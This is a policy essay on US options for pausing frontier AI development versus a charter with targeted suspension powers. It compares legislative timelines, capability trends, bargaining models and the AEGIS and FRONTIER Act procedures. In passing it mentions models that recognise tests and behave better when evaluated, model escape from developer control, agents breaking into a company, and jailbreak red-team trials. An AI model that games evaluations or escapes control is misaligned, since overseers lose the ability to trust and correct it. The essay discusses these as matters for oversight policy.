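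The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore disabled both models for every customer worldwide, including Americans, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier under a separate government approval.

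The episode shows that the government can already take a frontier model away from the public within a day. It is weaker evidence on whether the government could impose a pause, because the order restricted access to two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, although losing access for non-citizen staff must have hampered research. Export controls also depend on a foreigner being involved, so a company that used only American staff and kept a model to itself could probably go on training it. Anthropic and its competitors can also prepare to check nationality, which was the hard part for Anthropic this time. Greenberg Traurig was already advising AI developers to consider such checks. A second order of this kind might therefore cut off far fewer people.

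The order was also easy to reverse. The department imposed it without a vote and lifted it by letter, so such an order depends on the president's willingness, and Trump has said that he will not stifle the industry. Anthropic objected to the method, but EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Congress would have to create that process.

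### From proposal to force

AI legislation since 2021 has moved at more varied speeds than Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

The table counts months from the first formal step, which for most of these measures is the publication or introduction of the bill.

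| Measure | First step | What happened | Months to entry into force | Months to full application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025; last duties due August 2028 | 39 | 87 |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Never | Never |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Governor signed it, September 2025; in force January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
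| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Governor signed it, December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | 22 | 22 |
| British bill on the most powerful models | Government promise, July 2024 | No bill by September 2026 | None after 26 | None after 26 |

The 12-month figure for California somewhat understates how long the process took. SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and a report by an expert group that the governor had set up. Counting from the first bill, California took 23 months to get a frontier AI law into force. That law is also weaker than the vetoed bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not give the state power to suspend training.

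The European Union took longest. It was regulating AI in general, from hiring software to toys, and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, so they had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter have applied since August 2025, although the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them during the first year. Most of the remaining delay concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed some of the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and others from August 2027 to August 2028. This was partly because the technical standards were not ready, and a charter that leaves the detail until later could be delayed in the same way.

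Britain has been slower still on frontier AI. The new government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to do so.

A pause needs the same votes as a charter, so it can save time only after it is signed. It can take effect that day, while a charter may need a later start date, a regulator and detailed rules. California's SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signing and another three to come into force. If Congress introduced both a pause and a charter in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did, the pause would begin around October and the charter three months later, in January 2028. A charter that needed a new department would take longer, but Congress could give its simplest duties an earlier start date.

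Congress would probably move more slowly than California, since Trump could veto its bill. Legislatures can act within days in an emergency, but nobody can plan for an emergency. Neither kind of law is likely to be in force when Anthropic starts its next pretraining run, unless the company extends its delay well beyond January.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR publishes the most widely used measure of AI progress. It gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By spring 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos was at least 16 hours.

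If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* months. This growth depends heavily on *d*, and published estimates differ. METR's January 2026 estimates are 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later put the doubling time at around four months. The institute uses a stricter horizon, based on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

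| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 17-fold | about 295-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 196 days | about 3.6-fold | about 13-fold |

At the middle estimate, AI could handle tasks eight times as long by the time a law passed as quickly as SB 53 took effect, and 64 times as long if the law took about two years. Even at the slowest estimate, the models the law governed would be well ahead of those legislators had in mind when they drafted it.

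METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it is hard to tell whether the trend held through 2026. In March 2026, it also corrected a modelling assumption, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A system that succeeds half the time is far from reliable enough to work unsupervised. Handling tasks eight times as long also does not make a model eight times as dangerous, since some dangers may depend on skills that the tasks do not test, or may appear suddenly at a certain level of capability.

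The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which provides a check that does not depend on task length. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch found that progress sped up in 2024, and it estimates the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The points have no natural unit, but gains can be compared with each other. A law introduced when GPT-5 came out, and passed as quickly as SB 53, would have come into force in August 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 17 points higher than GPT-5, roughly the same gain as from GPT-4 to o1.

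In his September essay, Amodei claims that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The Epoch index does not show this so far. It rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to its earlier pace. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a few months is a short time to detect a change. A legislator could reasonably plan for steady, fast progress and treat further acceleration as a serious possibility.

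The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much growth a voluntary delay forgoes. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon grows by about 27% in six weeks and by about 6% in 11 days. It grows by roughly 40% to 67% over the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait. A company would forgo at most this much growth, since Anthropic continued other research during its delay and a waiting period would leave much of a developer's work unaffected.

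## Does pausing first lead to better rules?

If the tasks AI can handle become eight times as long before a law takes effect, legislators have to write rules for systems they have never seen. A pause would hold the technology roughly still while they worked. Its supporters also argue that a pause would prevent mistakes that no later law could undo, and that companies would want a law sooner if they had to stop work until one passed. This last argument concerns how strict the law would be as well as when it would arrive, and simple arithmetic shows when it holds.

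### Time to write the law

During the Biden administration, Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called for a moratorium on deploying new generative AI until "there is a robust regulatory framework in place," Common Dreams reported. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* now lists Public Citizen among its 18 partner organisations. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, similarly argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to legislate well.

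AP reported on 4 December 2026 that legislators in Congress had no clear consensus on the core ideas for an AI law. They had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, or even on whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI. More time might not settle these disagreements, because they are about power. Congress has done little in the more than three years since the open letter of 2023.

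A pause would help more with the technical parts of a law. If Congress wanted to require a test for dangerous hacking skills today, it would have to guess what models will be able to do when the law takes effect, and a test that is hard now may be useless by then. During a pause, officials could try the test on the strongest models, knowing that nothing stronger would appear before the vote. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful. If she is right, a pause would also keep oversight from getting harder before a new regulator starts work.

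### Mistakes that no law can undo

Congress can amend a bad law, but some mistakes in AI development may be permanent. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, anyone could copy them, and no later law could recall the copies. A system that escaped human control would be far worse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that the attempt to build superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette." Supporters of a pause argue that Congress could lift it if it turned out to be unnecessary, but nobody could reverse a catastrophe.

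This argument's strength depends on how likely such a mistake is before a charter could take effect. People who work on the technology take the possibility seriously. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted society to have the option to "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight." The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text.

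However, the signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, rather than to begin a slowdown immediately. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want governments to be able to stop AI development, but weaker evidence that these insiders would stop it before a law set out how to do so.

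### How a pause changes the bargaining

In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. Their example was an agency that wants a large budget and voters who have to approve it. The result depends on the default, which is the budget that applies if the voters refuse. The more the voters dislike the default, the larger the budget the agency can get them to accept.

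The same reasoning applies to AI law. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the strictness of the rules runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete halt). The proposer wants 8. The veto-holder, whose agreement the proposer needs, wants 3 and accepts anything no farther from 3 than the default. In the next Congress, the Democratic majority might be the proposer and President Trump the veto-holder, though his real preference may well be lower than 3.

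If the default is no rules, the veto-holder is 3 points from what it wants and will accept anything up to 6, so the proposer passes a law at 6. If the default is a pause, the veto-holder is 7 points away and will accept anything on the scale, so the proposer passes a law at 8. In general, if the default is *q*, the veto-holder accepts a law no stricter than 3 + |*q* − 3|, and the proposer passes a law at that limit or at 8, whichever is lower.

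| Default | Veto-holder's distance from it | Strictest law the veto-holder accepts | Resulting strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rules) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 (weak rules) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 (the veto-holder's choice) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 (pause) | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The model also explains why companies might start to lobby for a law during a pause. Without a pause, the default is 0, and a law of strictness 6 leaves the veto-holder exactly as far from its goal as before, so it has no reason to hurry. During a pause, the default is 10, and a law of strictness 8 brings the veto-holder 2 points closer to its goal, so each month of delay leaves it worse off than it would be under the law.

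Weak rules can make stricter ones harder to pass. If the default is already 2, the proposer can pass only a 4, because the veto-holder is fairly content and will reject anything much stricter. A weak charter could therefore leave people who want strict rules worse off than having no law at all. In practice the effect may be smaller, since a weak law can also create a regulator and reveal problems that change people's minds.

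The pause would make the law stricter even if the veto-holder wrote the bill. If the default were no rules, the side that wants 8 would accept any bill, so the veto-holder could pass its preferred 3. During a pause, the strict side would be only 2 points from its goal and would reject any bill below 6.

In practice, a pause would put more pressure on some companies than on others. A pause on training would let AI companies keep selling their existing models and save them the cost of training new ones. The leading company might even be comfortable with it, since nobody could overtake it. Companies that were behind, and chipmakers that depend on constant expansion, would probably feel the most pressure. A halt to data-centre construction, as in Sanders's first bill, would put pressure on a wider set of firms, including builders and electricity suppliers.

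### Who would pass the pause, and who would end it?

There are two problems. First, the same veto-holder would have blocked the pause, because a pause is 7 points from what it wants and having no rules is only 3 points away. Thinking ahead would not change its mind, because it prefers the law of strictness 6 it could get without a pause to the law of strictness 8 that would follow one.

The veto-holder would prefer a pause to no rules only if its preferred strictness rose from 3 to at least 5. At 4, it would already accept a law of strictness 8 without a pause. So a president alarmed enough to sign a pause would also be alarmed enough to sign the strict law.

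A pause could still help if the alarm were brief and the law were not ready. Suppose an accident moves the veto-holder from 3 to 5 for a few weeks. Congress might pass a short pause in that time, but not a 269-page charter. When the veto-holder moved back to 3, the pause would still be in force, and the proposer could pass its preferred 8. Without the pause, the proposer would have missed its chance and would get 6.

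Aroneanu expects a sudden change of this kind. He told AP that once the "let it rip" position on AI breaks, "it's going to break dramatically." Some Republicans have already joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down. If Aroneanu is right, supporters of strict rules should have a short pause bill ready. But a finished charter would serve them just as well, since it could pass in the same few weeks and would not need a pause to protect it.

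Another problem is that a proposer who wants 10 has no reason ever to end the pause, since any law would move policy away from its goal. This worry is realistic because Irreplaceable's campaign objects to AI companies for destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities, as well as for endangering human life, and its partners include climate groups and a nurses' union. Some of these partners might oppose restarting development even after regulators had dealt with the safety problems. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators who preferred the pause could keep it going.

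### Would anyone agree on what comes next?

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 letter, describes a "What Next?" problem. As a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, some to lift it, and some to impose different restrictions. Companies could not sensibly plan their hiring, research or products during the argument.

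One reply is that people already disagree about what should happen next, and development continues while they argue. Congress could also state in the original law what would end the pause. Companies could then plan around that condition, though people might then argue instead about whether companies had met it.

The objection is more serious for a short pause, because the veto-holder can wait for the fixed end date, which removes most of the bargaining advantage. Suppose the pause takes up a share *s* of the period that the veto-holder cares about, and the default is 0 afterwards. If the veto-holder waits, it will be 7 points from its goal during the pause and 3 points afterwards, an average of 3 + 4*s*. It will therefore accept a law up to 6 + 4*s*. For a six-month pause and a five-year period, *s* is 0.1 and the limit is 6.4, hardly better than the 6 the proposer could get with no pause.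 To get its 8, the proposer would need the veto-holder to expect a pause of two and a half years.

A court might also end a pause early. Brookings expected an immediate legal challenge, and saw a good though untested argument that the First Amendment protects a company's right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. If a judge suspended the pause while the case continued, the default would again be no rules. A charter could face similar challenges, but a court might strike down one of its duties and leave the others in force.

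### Overhang and the most careful companies

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose's case against a pause relied heavily on overhang, the risk that capabilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended. Astral Codex Ten explains that gradual progress lets developers fix faults in fairly simple systems before they build stronger ones. A sudden jump would skip the systems in between. It would also be bad for the new regulator, whose first serious case might be the most powerful model ever built.

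The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, close to the historical rate for AI chips, it would grow by about 15% during a six-month pause, by about 74% in two years, and 16-fold in ten. The hardware overhang from a short pause would therefore be modest. Progress in methods is harder to predict, since researchers could keep working on small models. Companies could also stockpile chips and money to use when the pause ended.

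Lawmakers could reduce the overhang by lifting the pause in steps. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a limit on training compute that governments raise gradually. Belrose doubted that politicians would be so patient and expected pressure to lift a pause as quickly as possible once countries outside it began to catch up. Chips would still improve during a halt to construction like the one in Sanders's data-centre bill, but it would create less overhang than a halt to training alone, because companies could not build new sites during the pause and fill them with idle chips.

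Belrose also worried that a pause could hinder safety research. A government that had banned frontier models might require researchers to get its approval for experiments on them, which would slow the work the pause was meant to allow. Researchers would also have only the models that existed when the pause began to study. Daniel Filan, another participant, disputed her claim that safety research before the arrival of advanced models had been worse than useless. Researchers also have far stronger models to study now than they did in 2023, so a pause now would limit them less than one would have then.

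The risk that careful companies fall behind is a strong argument against voluntary pauses, but a law with real penalties would bind careless companies too. Brookings doubted that the government could enforce such a law. It thought officials would have to rely on companies' own reports and would almost never catch a violator without a whistleblower, because data and computing power have so many ordinary uses. That seems too pessimistic for the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres, but it may be right about smaller projects that use computing power more efficiently.

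A careful company can also limit its own risk. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer stop work on more capable models and resume if its rivals fail to follow. In the meantime, it would move staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. Irving concedes that companies may find a conditional pause harder to promise than a simple one. They would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were really pausing, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

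### A pause that never ends

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might drag on, citing temporary moratoria that had become permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. He thought an indefinite pause on AI would either collapse and release a huge overhang, or survive only through increasingly harsh international pressure.

Political incentives make this plausible. An official who ends a pause will take the blame if something goes wrong, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the pause had ended a year earlier. The overhang also grows as a pause continues, so cautious officials have more reason each year to put off ending it.

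David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, was mostly convinced after the debate that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he did not believe a pause would stay in force once people agreed it no longer served a purpose. Scott Alexander thought better chips and methods would eventually let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers, and that governments would not be willing to stop them. This only partly reassured him that a pause would eventually end, because California had restricted housebuilding for decades without anything like a police state.

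An endless pause would be worse than a short one mainly because people would lose more benefits. Brookings expected AI to help with drug development, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, and was particularly concerned about delays to better education and cheaper legal help. People could still use today's tools, so they would lose only what the next models would have added. That loss might be small over six months, but over twenty years it could include cures for major diseases.

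Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. But he also thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. These are one writer's guesses, and many people would put both numbers much lower. Someone who holds both views can fear AI a great deal and still want any pause to be short and carefully designed.

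### What should end a pause?

A fixed date is the simplest condition for lifting a pause. Everybody knows when it has arrived, and a pause with an end date is less likely to become permanent by accident. But the date will arrive whether or not AI has become safer, and the veto-holder can wait for it.

A working regulator is a better sign that the country is ready, and Sanders and Casar chose this condition for their superintelligence bill. To end the pause, the government would need to be able to examine each new model and refuse permission for a dangerous one. That is much more achievable than having to declare that AI in general is safe.

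However, it would weaken Congress's bargaining power. The pause would end without another vote in Congress, so the companies would have no reason to accept a stricter law to get back to work. They would lobby the new department instead, and the president could have it settle for rules of strictness 3 unless Congress had put minimum requirements in the original act. The data-centre bill preserves Congress's bargaining power by requiring another law to end the moratorium, but that also makes it much easier for the moratorium to go on indefinitely.

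Some campaigners would end a pause only when the technology itself meets a standard. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the U.S. Senate bill on data centres quotes as a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, requires both scientific consensus and public buy-in before its prohibition is lifted. If scientists were satisfied but the public was not, the prohibition would continue.

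The statement's condition is easier to defend than PauseAI's because it applies to a narrower activity. Companies could keep developing many useful kinds of AI while superintelligence remained illegal. If the scientists took decades to agree, the public would lose less than under PauseAI's condition, which would delay all frontier AI development for just as long.

Either way, someone would have to measure agreement. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best remedies would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. He thinks their views will converge as the risks become more apparent. Manheim was also hopeful, because he concluded from the 2023 debate that its two sides disagreed mostly about what AI would do and much less about values, so evidence could eventually bring them together.

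Public buy-in is even less well defined. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but the statement does not specify what poll result, if any, would count as buy-in. A vote by elected representatives would be a clearer test, and would make the condition similar to the one in the data-centre bill.

### How a treaty might end

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, has examined the conditions for lifting a pause in more detail than most supporters of one. His paper, which he presented at a workshop in July 2026, concerns an agreement among the NATO countries and China to limit training compute. Such a limit would slow AI but not stop it, since developers could still improve their data and methods. Finke looked at eight sets of international agreements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of them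 specified what achievement would end the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

He judges each possible condition by whether it tracks the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when it has been met (verifiability), how much freedom it leaves to governments (sovereignty), and how well similar conditions have worked before (precedent). He gives the most weight to accuracy, then sovereignty.

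| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
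| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

None of these conditions rates high for both accuracy and verifiability. For example, an absence of incidents is fairly easy to check, but it would not show that AI would remain safe without the limit. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose.

Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition for relaxing a limit, but a test of it can mislead. Finke describes a trial in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get a protected AI system to produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when anyone could take part, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had used the original trial as its condition, governments would have relaxed the limit too soon.

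A council of experts could make a broader judgment, but the governments would first have to agree on what to ask it. Finke considers asking it whether the treaty substantially lowers the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years. A government that cared more about unemployment than extinction, or that was less cautious than the council, might reject the answer. It might also refuse to sign a treaty that gave the council so much power.

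Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions until later. The limit would apply immediately for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to deal with catastrophic misuse, severe damage to society and AI that escapes control. The governments would have to approve the conditions, which Finke thinks would keep them from being too lax or too strict. If the governments could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

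A country could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to compete and starts to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is around four months, so a member that gave notice at once could resume its own work in time to stay ahead. He would leave the withdrawal clause out if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

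The treaty is weak if the governments disagree, because it ends unless they all accept the conditions or an extension. A government that wants to resume unrestricted development can reject every proposal and wait. The data-centre bill has the opposite default, since the moratorium continues if Congress cannot agree. Finke's choice makes sense for a treaty, which countries join voluntarily and might avoid if they could not leave. Congress does not need the companies' consent, so it could choose a default between the two, such as a compute limit that rises by a fixed amount each year unless Congress votes to freeze it. That would reduce the overhang and make an endless pause less likely, but it would also give the companies less reason to accept a strict law.

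## Can a charter make a general pause unnecessary?

A compute limit that rises each year would still hold back every developer that reached it, including those whose models were harmless. A charter could avoid this by including a power to suspend development only where there was evidence of danger. Whether such a charter could replace a general pause depends mainly on whether that evidence would appear before the harm.

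### The case for stopping one model at a time

A targeted stop preserves far more of the benefits of AI development than a general one. People would keep getting better tools from every developer except the suspended one, and safety researchers would keep getting stronger models to study.

General rules tend to catch useful systems along with dangerous ones. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes this complaint about the Sanders and Casar bill. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to it. One of these traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors said in September that today's models could already automate it, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that people are using now. Under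 a charter, the government would instead have to show that a particular model was likely to do serious harm.

A charter can also protect companies from arbitrary decisions. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, objects that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no due process when it forced two models offline in June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the evidence in *AI #173*, writing that the alleged jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to fix faulty code, and that older models easily found the same weaknesses. If he is right, customers lost the model for 18 days over an ability that other products already had. A charter could require officials to put their evidence in writing so that the company could challenge it.

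Finally, a charter stays in force after a pause would have ended. Bullock argues that AI may need serious regulation within two years and that a government cannot build the expertise it would need in days or even months, so he wants it to start now. A pause alone would give officials little practice at judging new models.

### Five steps to a suspension

To suspend a model in time, someone has to run a test that reveals the danger, find that the danger meets the legal standard, notify whoever can act, and obtain an order. The order then has to stay in force through any appeal for as long as the danger lasts.

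How reliable the suspension power must be depends on the cost of a general pause and the expected damage the pause would prevent. Suppose a fully effective pause would cost society *C*, and that during the same period a dangerous model appears with probability *h* and does damage *L* unless someone stops it. If the suspension power fails with probability *m*, the expected damage from relying on it is *hmL*, which is less than the cost of the pause when *m* is below *C*/(*hL*). If *h* is 10% and *L* is 50 times *C*, the suspension power has to fail less than 20% of the time.

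If five steps each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five succeed together 77% of the time, so the suspension power would fail in 23% of cases, which is slightly too often. These numbers are invented, and a real regulator might get a second chance after missing a danger once. But the formula shows why people who agree about the tests can still disagree about a pause. Someone who thinks a model could kill everyone will set *L* so high that no realistic procedure is good enough, while someone who expects at worst an expensive cyberattack can accept a fairly unreliable procedure.

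Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act and the FRONTIER Act differ on the five steps. The table is based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and, for the Anthropic draft, on Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

| Step | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department examine developers periodically | Evaluators with a Commerce licence report at least every six months |
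| Finding | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | Same figures, longer list of causes |
| Notice | Evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours | Evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours |
| Order | Commerce asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C. | Commerce Secretary issues it, and it binds the developer on delivery |
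| Challenge | Court decides before the stop | Order stands unless someone gets it set aside, limited or suspended |

### Will the tests find the danger?

A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but it cannot easily prove that it can't, as the misleading trial Finke describes showed. Developers, including Anthropic, also reported in 2025 that their models sometimes recognise a test. A model may behave better when it detects a test, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

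The timing of the tests also matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Both proposals now cover a company's internal use of a model. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise hostile to Anthropic's draft, calls this a big improvement and says industry would have refused to consider it before the summer's break-ins.

Six months between reports is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold in that time. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would also have to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier clean finding no longer held, and the government could order an extra assessment at any time. These provisions help only if evaluators see what happens between reports. Bullock considers Anthropic's draft better on this point because it would keep evaluators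 employed continuously and give them better access to information.

Developers would hire their own evaluators under both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would forbid them to tie evaluators' pay to the results, but a developer could still choose a more lenient firm the following year. Bullock expects evaluators to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act would counter this with revocable licences for evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic's draft has no licensing. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to the draft, quotes Bullock calling licences the bare minimum. A stronger remedy would be for the government to assign an evaluator to each developer and pay for it with a levy on the industry.

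The government may also have too few people to do its part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a federal evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. The FRONTIER Act would also be slow to start. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator, for a total of about 18 months plus the time it took to license the first firm. The Secretary could issue emergency orders sooner, but with much less information.

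### From finding to order

Only three causes count under Anthropic's draft: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that fraud with AI would not qualify, however large. The FRONTIER Act's longer list includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as theft, extortion and violence by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A fraud that an AI carried out by itself could therefore qualify if it threatened more than $1 billion in property.

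Mowshowitz argues that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything under thresholds this high. That is probably right about a suspension. But the thresholds describe a risk of harm rather than harm already done, so an evaluator could argue that agents able to escape and break into one company might soon do far worse. It would be difficult to prove that the worse harm was imminent.

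Vague terms cause delays too. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

The 72-hour limit on notice is the most precise part of either procedure. If an evaluator decided on Monday morning that a model was about to escape control, Commerce might not hear until Thursday morning. If the department then took two days to prepare its case and a judge took one more, the order under Anthropic's draft would arrive on Sunday, six days after the evaluator's decision. If the Secretary could act on the evidence within a day, an order under the FRONTIER Act would arrive on Friday. Either order would probably come soon enough to stop people from using a model to design a biological weapon, which they would still have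 to make, but neither would come in time to stop a cyberattack already under way.

But the notice period starts only when someone detects the problem, and by Sanders's account OpenAI took nearly two weeks to do that in the summer. Cutting the period from three days to one would have saved two days at most, while better monitoring could have saved many more. Drafters have already shortened the comparable deadline for developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that the deadline for reporting a serious incident fell from 15 days in the Great American draft to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, and that three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any harm. The government would learn about many problems it had no power to stop.

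People disagree most sharply about the court order. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, objects that under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to the department's judgment. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be told to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

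Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino thinks the power to halt a model is substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. He wants courts to act on such cases as quickly as they can act on urgent workplace dangers, and he accepts that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Bullock also sees a reason for caution, because a president who disliked an AI company could easily misuse an emergency shutdown.

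Mowshowitz replies that the workplace example supports his side. Under federal workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, and the order lasts at most five days. A similar rule for AI would work better than either proposal's starting point. The Commerce Department could stop a model immediately, and the stop would lapse within days unless a judge extended it. The company would get a prompt hearing, and the model would stay off while the case was argued.

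Developers must also be physically able to obey an order. Scripps News reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful models. If a model had already copied itself elsewhere, or thieves had taken its weights, shutting it down at the company would not be enough.

### The argument against waiting

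*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments could not leave a pause until later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. If a government waited for proof of such abilities, the model that provided it might already be too dangerous.

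They also argue that a halt is much easier to enforce before such a model exists. Inspectors can look for the concentrations of chips that frontier training needs. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must also control who runs it, which requires more intrusive surveillance. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and states may build secret facilities. Suspending a model leaves a similar problem, because its weights still exist and somebody could steal them or switch the model back on.

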